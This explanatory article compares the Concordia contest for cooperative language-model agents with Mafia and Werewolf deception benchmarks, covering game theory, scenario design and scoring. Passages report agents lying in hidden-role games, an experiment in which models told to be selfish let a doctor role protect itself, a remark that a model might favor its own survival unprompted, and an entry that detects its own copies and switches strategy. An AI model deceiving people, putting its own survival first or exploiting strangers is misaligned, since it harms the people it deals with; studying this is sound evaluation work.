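# Tournaments that test social reasoning in language-model agents: the Concordia contest and the Mafia benchmarks compared

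## What mixed-motive games are, and whether Mafia is one

Social-reasoning tournaments are evaluations in which language-model agents bargain, form alliances, lie and vote against one another, and are scored on the outcome. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the code that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and turns its text into actions. The scaffold includes the prompts, any calculations and the order of the model calls. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write an agent as LLM(*f*(*o*)), where the scaffold *f* turns an observation *o* into a prompt and the model's reply becomes the agent's move. Two agents built on the same model with different scaffolds can therefore play quite differently.

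Most tests of language models are static benchmarks, in which every model answers the same questions and is scored against a fixed answer key. This works well for arithmetic but badly for negotiation, because the best opening price depends on what the other side will accept, and the other side is guessing too. Having agents play out the negotiation removes the need for an answer key, but an agent's score then depends on who else is playing. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, when they built an agent for Avalon, a game related to Mafia. The agent's teammates might follow a strategy that clashed with its own, or no consistent strategy at all, and no single measure of performance covers every such group.

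How much the other players matter, and in what way, depends on whose interests agree with whose.

### Zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games

In the tables below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players, one side's gain is the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

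| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The fixed total could be 1 or 10 instead of zero, since subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences. More importantly, a player who tosses the coin averages 0 in this game against any opponent. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a safe strategy of this kind, which is one reason AI research has relied on such games for so long. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) consider this a weakness too, because an agent that can play safe against every opponent never has to adapt to any of them.

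Games of pure common interest are at the other end. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines these as games in which an increase in one player's payoff always comes with an increase in the others'. Two drivers choosing a side of the road are in roughly this position.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

They can still crash, but neither has any reason to lie about which side they mean to take.

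Mixed-motive games fall between pure common interest and pure conflict, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They are the ordinary case. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, counting only the order of the players' preferences, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine-learning research had nonetheless concentrated on conflict. By their rough keyword count, work on pure conflict accounted for 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics.

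The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). If both defect for that reason, they score 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

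In the Stag Hunt two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here nobody gains by letting a cooperative partner down, since a hunter who joins the partner in hunting the stag gets 4, and one who catches a hare instead gets 3. But a hunter can't be sure that the partner will cooperate. If a hunter thinks the partner will go for the stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* on average and the hare 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the stag is the better bet only when *p* is above one half. Talk can raise *p*, but a promise to hunt the stag doesn't prove that the speaker will do it. Even a hunter who plans to catch a hare wants the other to go after the stag, because the hare hunter then gets 3 instead of 1.

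Both games are social dilemmas, meaning that what tempts or frightens each individual works against what is good for the group. For two players Leibo and colleagues make this exact. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation *R* (reward), for mutual defection *P* (punishment), for cooperating with a defector *S* (sucker) and for defecting on a cooperator *T* (temptation). The game is a social dilemma if

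- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being the sucker;
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that the pair cannot do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, has only greed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the same kind of test to each player separately, for cases where the two sides have unequal stakes. Many mixed-motive games fall outside the definition. For example, a buyer and a seller who both profit from a sale and disagree only about the price have mixed motives but no constant temptation to wreck the deal.

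### The rules of Mafia

Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow, is a hidden-role game in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. A moderator secretly gives each player a role and tells the mafia who their fellow members are, while the other players, called the town, learn only their own role. Play alternates between night, when the mafia secretly agree on a victim, who leaves the game, and day, when all the survivors talk and then vote one player out. Many versions give the town a detective (or seer), who learns one player's side each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player from the night's attack. The town wins once it has removed every mafia member. The mafia usually win as soon as they equal the rest in number, because the others can then no longer outvote them. Werewolf is the same game with wolves and villagers.

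The versions that language models play are small. The one in *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four plain villagers. Secret Mafia, one of the games in the live arena *MINDGAMES* (2026), can start with two mafia among six players. The game in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) has two mafia and eight other players, with no special roles on either side.

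### Whether the label fits

Several recent papers would put Mafia among the mixed-motive games. Fauchard and colleagues use that term for Werewolf. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) uses the phrase "mixed cooperative-competitive", and *MultiAgentBench* (2025), a collection of tasks for groups of agents, describes Werewolf as partly about balancing individual interests against group goals.

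Under the standard rules, Mafia is a zero-sum game between two teams, so it is not a mixed-motive game in the strict sense. *Mafia*, a mathematical study of the game by Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), states that the objectives belong to the groups and that individual players do not care whether they survive as long as their side wins. *Hidden-Role Games*, by Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), includes the same assumption in its general definition, in which members of a team share one utility function and the game between the two teams is zero-sum. Any two players in Mafia therefore have either identical or completely opposed interests, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player has reason both to cooperate with the other and to exploit them.

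One formal definition seems to give the opposite verdict. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images as well as text, counts a game as mixed-motive if the players' rewards are neither identical nor sum to zero. Now take *Hidden Agenda*, a DeepMind game in the Mafia family in which one impostor faces four crewmates. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Agenda*, give every member of the winning team +4 and every member of the losing team −4. When the crew wins, the payoffs come to 16 − 4 = 12, which is not zero. But this is bookkeeping. Count the impostor's payoff four times over and the sum is zero in every win or loss, while nobody at the table wants anything different from before. (The training setup also had small personal rewards, such as −1 for a crewmate whom the impostor freezes. Those do give a player a private stake.)

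Mafia still feels like a mixed-motive game because a town player does not know who shares its interests. Serrino and colleagues pose this problem as "who is on my team?" and contrast hidden-role games with team games such as Dota, where everyone knows the teams. A villager has to weigh trusting another player, who may be an ally or an enemy, against voting them out. To the villager, this choice resembles the Stag Hunt. However, the villager is uncertain about the other player's role, which the moderator settled before play began and which no offer or promise can change.

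Braverman and colleagues in effect test this reading. Without a detective, and with the citizens playing as well as possible, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafia is of the order of the square root of the number of players, which is 100 in a town of 10,000. With a single detective, the mafia need to be a fixed fraction of the whole population to stay competitive. Adding the detective changes what one citizen can find out and pass on, but not anyone's interests. If the game were hard because of conflicting motives within the town, one more source of information should not make so large a difference.

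In a related result, Carminati and colleagues show that it matters a great deal which side commits to its strategy first in hidden-role games, whereas the order makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games. If the mafia had to commit first, the town could agree on a passphrase that the mafia did not know and use it to expose them in the opening round. Mafia is therefore not equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, even though the teams' payoffs are purely opposed.

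A small change to the players' goals makes Mafia a mixed-motive game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of football, a pure team game that becomes mixed-motive once each player also wants to be the one who scores. Fauchard and colleagues made a similar change to Werewolf by instructing one player to care only about its own survival and leaving the other seven loyal to their teams. They tested four models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. When every player was loyal, the village won about 71% of games. One self-interested player on the village side lowered that by 13.75% on average, though the drop was statistically significant in only a few combinations. Selfish doctors did the most damage because they used their protection on themselves more often. With the model Qwen 3.5, they did so 38% of the time, compared with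 5.7% for loyal doctors. Even so, selfish players did not survive significantly more often.

That experiment is the best argument for the looser usage, since it shows how little has to change to make Mafia mixed-motive. A language model might also favor its own survival without being told to. But the experimenters had to add the conflict between personal and team gain. An agent that follows the ordinary rules never faces that choice, so its win rate is weak evidence of how it would choose.

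### So Long Sucker and the third player

A game with a fixed total payoff can still have mixed motives. One example is So Long Sucker, which Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950. It has four players, and the last to survive wins. Each starts with chips of one colour. On a turn, a player puts a chip on a pile and, within certain limits, names who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the owner of that colour captures the pile. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless someone lends them one.

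Players may make any deal they like in front of the others, but no rule enforces it. *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) works through an example. It is Yellow's turn, and Yellow is low on chips. Red proposes that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty pile and give Red the next turn. Red will then capture another pile and return the yellow chip in it to Yellow. Red cannot make that capture without Yellow's help, and Yellow badly needs the chip. After the capture, Yellow will be eliminated unless Red keeps the promise.

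The total payoff is constant. One player wins and three lose, or, in a variant with graded scores, the players get 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in the order in which they go out, always 10 in all. Red and Yellow can still both gain from their deal, because Blue and Green lose by the same amount. Suppose all four begin with a 25% chance of winning, and the deal raises Red and Yellow to 40% each while Blue and Green drop to 10% each. The sum is still 100%. Red and Yellow are also rivals, because only one of them can be the last survivor, and if they outlast the others, the game between them becomes pure conflict.

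In any game, three players cannot all be complete enemies of one another. If A's gain were always B's loss, and B's loss always C's gain, then A and C would want the same things. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that pure conflict is almost entirely confined to two-player games, since a third player typically gives at least one pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the remaining player.

Hughes and colleagues show how a fixed total can hide a social dilemma. In their three-player game Matching, each player picks one of two actions and the payoffs always add up to 1. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3. If one stands alone, that player gets nothing and the other two take 1/2 each. Let the third player stubbornly repeat one action. The two who remain can copy it or differ from it:

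| | Differ | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Differ** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Copy** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Differing together is best for the pair and leaves the stubborn player with nothing, but a player who differs alone does very badly. By the inequalities above, this is a social dilemma driven by fear, closely related to the Stag Hunt, even though the game's total payoff is constant. In the learning dynamics that Hughes and colleagues computed, two independent learners ended up copying the stubborn player from any start other than the ideal one, for 1/3 each. Of 1,000 random games of the same general form as Matching, 54% contained a dilemma of this kind.

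For a game with many players, the useful question is therefore whether they can choose their allies. They can in So Long Sucker and in the board game Diplomacy. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) treats the seven-player form of Diplomacy as a standard mixed-motive testbed. In Mafia, the roles players are dealt determine their allies. A villager may be fooled into helping the mafia, but cannot profit by changing sides.

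### Two kinds of tournament

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, used mixed-motive games. The announcement, NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, describes scenarios with unfamiliar co-players in which "cooperation is valuable but hard to achieve". The contest tested which agents could create mutual gains with those co-players.

Mafia-type tournaments test which agents can deceive the other team or detect its deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* gives a good reason for choosing Mafia, which is that players must carry out all their strategy through talk. Some of these tournaments use full games with many roles. The Mini-Mafia Benchmark in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), the closest match to the name "MafiaBench", uses a simpler, less realistic game to measure each skill separately.

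## How the Concordia contest measured cooperation with strangers

An agent that always reaches a deal with one familiar partner may have learned only how that partner bargains. The organisers of the Concordia contest therefore treated cooperative ability as a kind of generalisation, meaning good performance in cases that neither the agent nor its designers have seen. Smith and colleagues extend Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, to include a wide range of co-players. Entrants had to build agents that could role-play people in "groups that also contain strangers" (CBMM, *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024*, 2024).

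### Melting Pot

The method comes from Melting Pot, a collection of tests for agents that learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, wanted to reduce the work needed to test generalisation. Such tests need tasks on which the agents never trained, and building one new environment takes about as much work as making a computer game. But in a game with several players, the other players are part of the problem each agent has to solve, so replacing them turns an old game into a new task. Leibo and colleagues trained extra players for this purpose, kept them out of the tested agents' training, and created more than 80 test scenarios.

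Most of the contest's vocabulary dates from then. The substrate is the world and its rules, and the background population is the set of players the organisers supply. Together they make a scenario. The focal agent is the agent being tested.

A scenario also fixes how many of the players are focal. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some behavior works only in one of these cases. In Clean Up, a Melting Pot substrate, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if the river gets too dirty. A lone agent that only picks berries does well among players who clean the river, but a group of such agents would soon have nothing to pick. Melting Pot therefore has a visitor mode, in which background players outnumber focal ones, and a resident mode,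 in which focal players outnumber background ones.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the public competition that used these tests in 2023. It drew more than 600 participants, and the organisers scored the 23 teams in the final phase on 51 scenarios they had not seen. The agents moved around small pixel worlds and did not talk. Leibo and colleagues had already named communication as the largest area of research missing from their suite. The Concordia contest, which NeurIPS announced as building on the 2023 competition, applied the same design to agents that do almost everything by talking.

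### Substrates, scenarios and scores

Formally, Smith and colleagues define a substrate as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards, *E* = ⟨*S*, *O*, *A*, *p*⟩. *S* is the set of possible world states, *O* is the set of observations each player might receive, and *A* is the set of actions each player might take. The function *p* gives the probability of each next state and of what each player then observes, given the current state and everyone's actions. Melting Pot's substrates also included a reward for each player, but Smith and colleagues attach a score to the scenario instead.

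A strategy π gives the probability of each action an agent might take after any history of what it has observed and done. A scenario *G* = ⟨*E*, ρ, *m*⟩ consists of a substrate *E*, a strategy ρ for the background players, and a mode *m*, which is either resident or visitor. The score *s*(*G*, π) is a single number for how well the focal strategy π does in that scenario.

The modes test different properties. Smith and colleagues take these from evolutionary game theory, where a standard question is whether a population that follows one strategy can survive the arrival of a few individuals that follow another. In resident mode, most players are copies of the focal agent. If the few background players are cooperative, the scenario tests whether cooperation stays stable. If they are not, it tests whether the copies can keep cooperating without letting the background players undermine them. In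 visitor mode, a single focal agent joins a group with its own habits. If that group cooperates, the scenario tests whether the agent can recognise and adopt the group's way of cooperating, even if it would cooperate differently among copies of itself.

The contest can measure cooperation only if agents benefit from cooperating, so the protocol uses only what Smith and colleagues call cooperation-eliciting scenarios. In these, an agent can reach its own goal only by finding and achieving mutual gains. To build a scenario, they sort the strategies available in a substrate into cooperative and uncooperative ones, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who simplified many social problems to a choice between two options. They then write background players with recognisably human habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or a willingness to cooperate only when others do, and choose them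 so that the focal agent can gain from cooperating.

The formal score is the proportion of players in the scenario who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. If four out of five villagers contribute to a common defence, for instance, the score is 0.8. This measure avoids a hard problem in welfare economics, how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, but it requires the organisers to decide beforehand which behavior counts as cooperative.

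### The five substrates

The contest used five substrates, all of them situations told in words.

| Substrate | Situation | What the players can gain together | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants play a series of small games, talking before each one and then committing to a choice | The better joint outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt | Temptation to defect, and doubt about promises |
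| Pub Coordination | Friends decide which pub to go to, and a pub may turn out to be closed | An evening in company | Different favourite pubs, and news that not everyone has heard |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants in Fruitville bargain over several rounds | Profitable sales | Each wants the better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or work, while a boss and a labor organiser try to influence them | Higher wages, if enough of them strike | A day on strike costs a day's pay |
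| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | A common defence | Each village has to contribute, and influential villagers have to agree |

The stories are meant to disguise the games as well as make them more lifelike. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) warns that asking a language model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a valid test, because its training data includes many papers about the game. Many researchers think the test becomes valid if a different story hides the game. If so, Labor Collective Action should be a more valid test than Reality Show, where the famous games are easier to recognize.

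The substrates also require different skills. Smith and colleagues tagged each one with the skills they expected it to require before the contest began, so they could not fit the tags to the results. Haggling is tagged with negotiation and calculation, while Pub Coordination is tagged with coordination, persuasion, hidden information and social networks.

### One game of Haggling, turn by turn

Concordia, the software behind the contest, is a library that Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote mainly for simulating human societies. They borrowed its structure from table-top role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which players say what they want to do and a game master says what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a program that uses a language model, and it and the players write in ordinary English. The game master also tracks "grounded variables", such as how much money each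 character has, and can stop characters from spending more than they have.

Smith and colleagues quote some lines from a real game of Haggling. A contest entry plays Maeve Parsnipvale, who is selling bruised apples to Linnea. They don't give the payoffs. The example below follows Concordia's basic sequence and uses Maeve's actual offers, but the costs, resale value, price limits and final price are illustrative.

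1. The game master updates its record of the world and sends Maeve the part of it that she can observe. She learns, say, that Linnea is at her stall and has noticed the bruises. She does not learn what the apples are worth to Linnea.
2. Maeve's scaffold stores this observation in a long-term memory. Separate components of the scaffold then write short statements about her situation, for example one about who she is and another about her plan. The scaffold joins the statements into a prompt and asks the model what Maeve does next.
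3. The model's reply has Maeve explain that she paid two coins apiece for the apples but would let them go for one and a half. So far this is only an attempted action.
4. The game master decides what comes of the attempt and writes an event statement, such as that Maeve has offered the apples at one and a half coins each. Its model call has the same form as the agent's, with the attempted action added to the prompt. The event goes into the game master's memory, and Linnea receives it as an observation.
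5. Linnea's agent goes through the same steps and offers one coin each. On her next turn Maeve calls that a bit low and suggests one and a quarter. Suppose Linnea accepts. The game master moves the coins and the apples, and the bargaining ends.
6. A reward model, also based on a language model, turns the outcome into a number for each player.

Suppose the apples cost Maeve one coin each, so she was bluffing when she talked of two coins. Linnea can resell them for two coins each, and the possible prices run from half a coin to two coins. Maeve's payoff per apple is the price minus her cost, and Linnea's is the resale value minus the price. If there is no sale, both get nothing. At a price of 1.25 coins, Maeve makes 0.25 coins per apple and Linnea makes 0.75.

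Raw payoffs like these can't be compared with the results of a strike or an evening at the pub. For their analysis of the scores, Smith and colleagues therefore rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario:

rescaled score = (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If Maeve is the focal agent, her minimum is −0.5 (a sale at half a coin) and her maximum is 1 (a sale at two coins).

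| Outcome | Maeve's payoff | Linnea's payoff | Total | Maeve's rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sale at 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sale at 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sale at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With limits of this kind, an agent that never agrees to anything still gets a third of the maximum, and one that splits the gains evenly gets two thirds. Only a seller who takes all the gains gets a 1. The contest's real limits may well have been different, but in any bargaining scenario where the maximum is the best result for one player, a score below 1 can reflect fairness rather than failure. The 2023 Melting Pot competition instead scaled scores by the best and worst results of existing baseline agents, so a score above 1 meant that an entry had beaten the best baseline.

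The payoffs also contain information that the conversation lacks. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise the game, and the summary praises Maeve's flexibility and "cooperative intent". But if she really had paid two coins for each apple, the same friendly concession would have left her with a loss of three quarters of a coin.

### What entrants could know in advance

The contest had a development phase, from 15 September to 15 November 2024, and then an evaluation phase. During development, teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours. The organisers ran it on public scenarios with background players they had written, and a leaderboard showed the scores. The final agents were due on 19 November, and the organisers then ran them on scenarios they had held back. In all, 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

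Smith and colleagues call this separation a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Entrants knew how the organisers would measure cooperation, but not where their agent would be placed or whom it would meet. Each character also had its own memories, personality and social position, so a team could not tailor its agent to one character.

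The contest tested agents with unfamiliar co-players more thoroughly than in unfamiliar situations. Development and evaluation used the same five substrates. For the held-out scenarios, the organisers changed the time and place of the story and the number of players, and introduced new background players. A team that had worked out how to handle a strike in development would face another strike in evaluation, in a different setting and among different workers. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can cooperate with strangers, but a weaker test of whether it can recognise a kind of dilemma its designers never considered. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the 14 held-out scenarios cover only a small part of the situations an agent might face.

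Cooperation was supposed to benefit agents, but the organisers deliberately made some held-out scenarios exceptions by filling them with uncooperative co-players. They wanted to see whether agents would notice that they had nothing to gain from cooperating.

Until the last stage, the organisers had created all the strangers themselves. In the last stage, separately built entries played one another (cross-play). Smith and colleagues refer to both a "top five" and a "top six" of finalists, but their tables show that the final six were the five submissions with the highest Elo ratings, which are scores based on match results, plus a baseline called the rational agent.

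### One model for every entry

Teams submitted only scaffolds, and for the evaluation every scaffold ran on the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. The organisers had compared it with other models, including Llama and Mistral, and judged that it gave the best performance for its cost.

Because every entry ran on the same model, a reliable difference between two agents' scores had to come from their scaffolds. The shared model also kept richer teams from winning by paying for a stronger one. The organisers also limited the number of model calls per step and the length of inputs and outputs, so that a team could not gain an advantage by having the model consider each move dozens of times.

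The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* puts the computing support for contestants at $33,000. Even so, when Smith and colleagues surveyed the teams afterwards, 14 of the 20 that replied said limited computing resources had held them back, for example by restricting how much they could test.

The contest can't show how well language models in general cooperate, because it tested only one fairly small model from 2024. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which makes it hard to tell a poor strategy from a good one that the model could not carry out. Many entrants found that their agents said one thing in conversation and then did another, and survey respondents named the model's limitations as the main obstacle.

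The other drawback is that the best scaffold for Gemma 2 9B may not be the best for another model. For example, a scaffold that makes the model list each co-player's goals before it acts could greatly help a model that would otherwise fail to account for them, but only add unnecessary calls for one that already does. Testing this would require running the same scaffolds on several models. Comparing the models themselves would require the opposite of the contest's design, with one scaffold and many models.

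The only computing requirement that Smith and colleagues list for repeating their experiments is access to Gemma, so the organisers probably used it for the background players and the game master as well as the entries. If so, the game master was no more capable than the players.

### Cooperation as defined and as scored

An agent's score is formally defined as the share of players who cooperate, but the contest ranked agents by their individual returns, meaning the payoffs they earned for themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, the organisers' page for entrants, has a similar mismatch. It defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but announces a ranking by average returns.

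Smith and colleagues justify the switch by how they built the scenarios. If an agent can do well for itself only by cooperating, its own payoff is a good measure of how well it cooperates. They add that defecting "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's own result. This claim is weaker than the "only" in the definition, and whether it holds depends on what the other players do.

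For example, suppose four workers can each strike or work, and the boss raises wages if at least three strike. The raise is worth 4 to every worker, including any who stayed at work, and a day at work pays another 1. These numbers are also illustrative. The table gives the focal worker's payoff, followed by the share of workers on strike.

| Other workers on strike | Focal agent strikes | Focal agent works |
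|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 100% | 5, 75% |
| 2 | 4, 75% | 1, 50% |
| 1 | 0, 50% | 1, 25% |

The two measures agree only in the middle row, where the focal agent's decision determines whether the strike succeeds. In the top row, the others will win the raise anyway, so the agent gets a higher return by staying at work and free-riding on them. In the bottom row, the strike will fail whatever the agent does. The return seems the better measure there, because an agent that strikes scores higher on the head count but gives up a day's pay for nothing.

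Repeated play brings the measures closer together. Labor Collective Action lasts several days. If the other workers strike only as long as everyone else does, a free rider earns 5 on the first day and 1 on the second, while a loyal striker earns 4 each day. If the others are naive altruists who strike regardless, a free rider earns more than a striker every day.

Resident mode helps as well. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues average the returns of the *m* focal players and leave the background players out:

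focal score = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₘ) / *m*

In one version of the strike, three copies of the focal agent play with one background worker who always strikes. If all the copies strike, each gets 4, and if they all stay at work, each gets 1, so always free-riding fails. When two copies haggle with each other, any gain one makes on price is the other's loss, so their average score depends only on whether they make a profitable deal. An agent that can tell the modes apart could still cooperate with its copies and take advantage of strangers. At least one entry, Sherlock, looked for other agents like itself and switched strategies according to whether it found any, although its designers did not describe this as a way of exploiting strangers.

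The measures differ most for haggling in visitor mode. If making a deal is the cooperative choice, every sale in the earlier table counts as full cooperation, since both merchants agreed to it. Maeve's rescaled score for those sales ranges from 0 to 1. A ranking by returns therefore rewards both hard bargaining and the ability to reach a deal, without separating the two.

Scoring agents only by how much they help the group would also have problems. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise everyone's reward were often less robust among unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own. The contest was also not looking for agents that any stranger could exploit.

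A better remedy is to report the other players' scores too. Trivedi and colleagues use social welfare, the sum of all players' returns, to define cooperative behavior, but they too rank entries only by the focal players' returns. Leibo and colleagues had suggested also reporting the background players' average return, to check whether the focal agents do well by making others worse off. Concordia's game master scored the co-players as well as the focal agent, so the organizers could have ranked entries on both. In the illustrative Haggling game, Maeve's highest possible score would then appear next to Linnea's payoff of zero.

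## What the Concordia contest found

The average entry in the Concordia contest scored 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible returns in each scenario. Smith and colleagues rightly conclude that agents have considerable room to improve, but even a perfectly cooperative agent would not score 1, because fair deals can yield less than the maximum and there was little to gain from uncooperative co-players. Scores also varied greatly between scenarios. The average was close to 0.9 in one and above 0.5 in several others, but below 0.5 in most.

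Smith and colleagues report a standard error of 0.005 for the average, so the average is precise for these 14 scenarios. It is a much less precise estimate of how the same agents would do in new ones. If the scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the standard error for a new set of 14 would be 0.2/√14, or about 0.05.

The organisers ran the rational agent, a ready-made agent from the Concordia library, alongside the entries. It is a better baseline than the theoretical maximum. Because some scenarios are harder than others, Smith and colleagues used a regression that gives each scenario its own starting level and estimates how far each entry lies above or below the rational agent. Only five of the 25 entries did significantly better than the rational agent. Most of the others did about as well or significantly worse.

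The Cooperative AI Foundation had earlier announced that 15 entries beat the best baseline. The two counts are compatible because the rational agent came 16th in the Elo ranking of the held-out scenarios, so 15 entries finished above it, but most of their leads were too small to rule out chance. Even the leader scored 1588, only 111 points more than the rational agent's 1477. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead should win about 65% of comparisons.

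The baseline may also have changed late. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, a copy of the library's release notes, lists improvements to the baseline agents and alternative versions of the rational agent on 25 November 2024, six days after the final entries were due. Teams may therefore have tested their agents against a weaker rational agent than the one in the final ranking.

### What made a scenario hard

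To estimate how much each of the pre-assigned skill tags affected scores, Smith and colleagues used another regression. In simplified form,

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₈*x*₈

Here μ is an agent's expected score, each *x* is 1 if the scenario has a certain tag and 0 if it doesn't, and each *b* is the effect of that tag. The logarithm keeps μ between 0 and 1 no matter how many effects are added. It also makes the same effect change the score more in the middle of the scale than near the ends. With *b* = −0.6, an expected score of 0.55 falls to 0.40, while one of 0.90 falls to 0.83. In the full model, each agent has its own *b* for every tag, since one agent may be better at persuasion than another, and the effects of different tags can be correlated.

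Five tags each cost the average agent between 10 and 20 percentage points:

| Tag | What the agent has to do | Substrates with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convince others by argument | All except Haggling |
| Convention following | Adopt norms that emerge during play | Reality Show |
| Negotiation | Get the best result for itself by talking to others | Haggling, State Formation |
| Discouraging antisocial behavior | Notice uncooperative actions and punish them | Reality Show, Labor Collective Action |
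| Coordination | Match its choices to those of others | Pub Coordination |

Smith and colleagues take the negative effects as a sign that the contest works. Scores fell in scenarios that call for persuasion, as they should if agents are poor at it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were eight tags and only five substrates. If every scenario has the same tags as its substrate, there are at most five combinations of tags. The scores can then determine at most five numbers, but the equation has nine (*a* and the eight *b*s), so the rest depends on the model's prior assumptions about the likely size of the effects. For example, convention following occurs only in Reality Show, so its effect can't be separated from anything else that makes Reality Show difficult, such as keeping track of payoffs across a series of different games. Persuasion occurs in every substrate except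 Haggling, so its effect is mostly a comparison between Haggling and the other four.

The rescaling could also produce a tag effect by itself. Suppose the maximum in Pub Coordination is the score an agent gets when all its friends come to its own favourite pub every time. Friends who took turns would then score below 1 however well they coordinated, and agents would appear weak in scenarios tagged for coordination.

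It is safer to conclude that the agents did badly in some kinds of situation than that they lacked particular skills. Smith and colleagues write in their introduction that some agents had moderate success in negotiation, yet negotiation is one of the five tags associated with lower scores in the regression. Both could be true if, for example, the agents did much better in Haggling than in State Formation.

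### Persuasion and the ability profiles

The regression describes the average agent. To find out how individual agents differed, Smith and colleagues used Measurement Layouts, a statistical method for inferring abilities that can't be observed directly. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from the questions the student gets right and how hard those questions are. Here the scenarios take the place of the questions. Each scenario makes certain demands, and the method estimates the abilities that best account for an agent's scores across all of them.

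Suppose two agents do equally well in Haggling, but one does much worse than the other in scenarios tagged with persuasion. The model will assign that agent a lower persuasion ability.

The demands were the tags, the substrate and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. Smith and colleagues kept only the tags associated with lower scores, so that every remaining tag represented extra difficulty. They fitted the profiles on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and showed profiles only for agents where the model explained at least 35% of the variation in the test scores.

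Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the rational agent. The lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.

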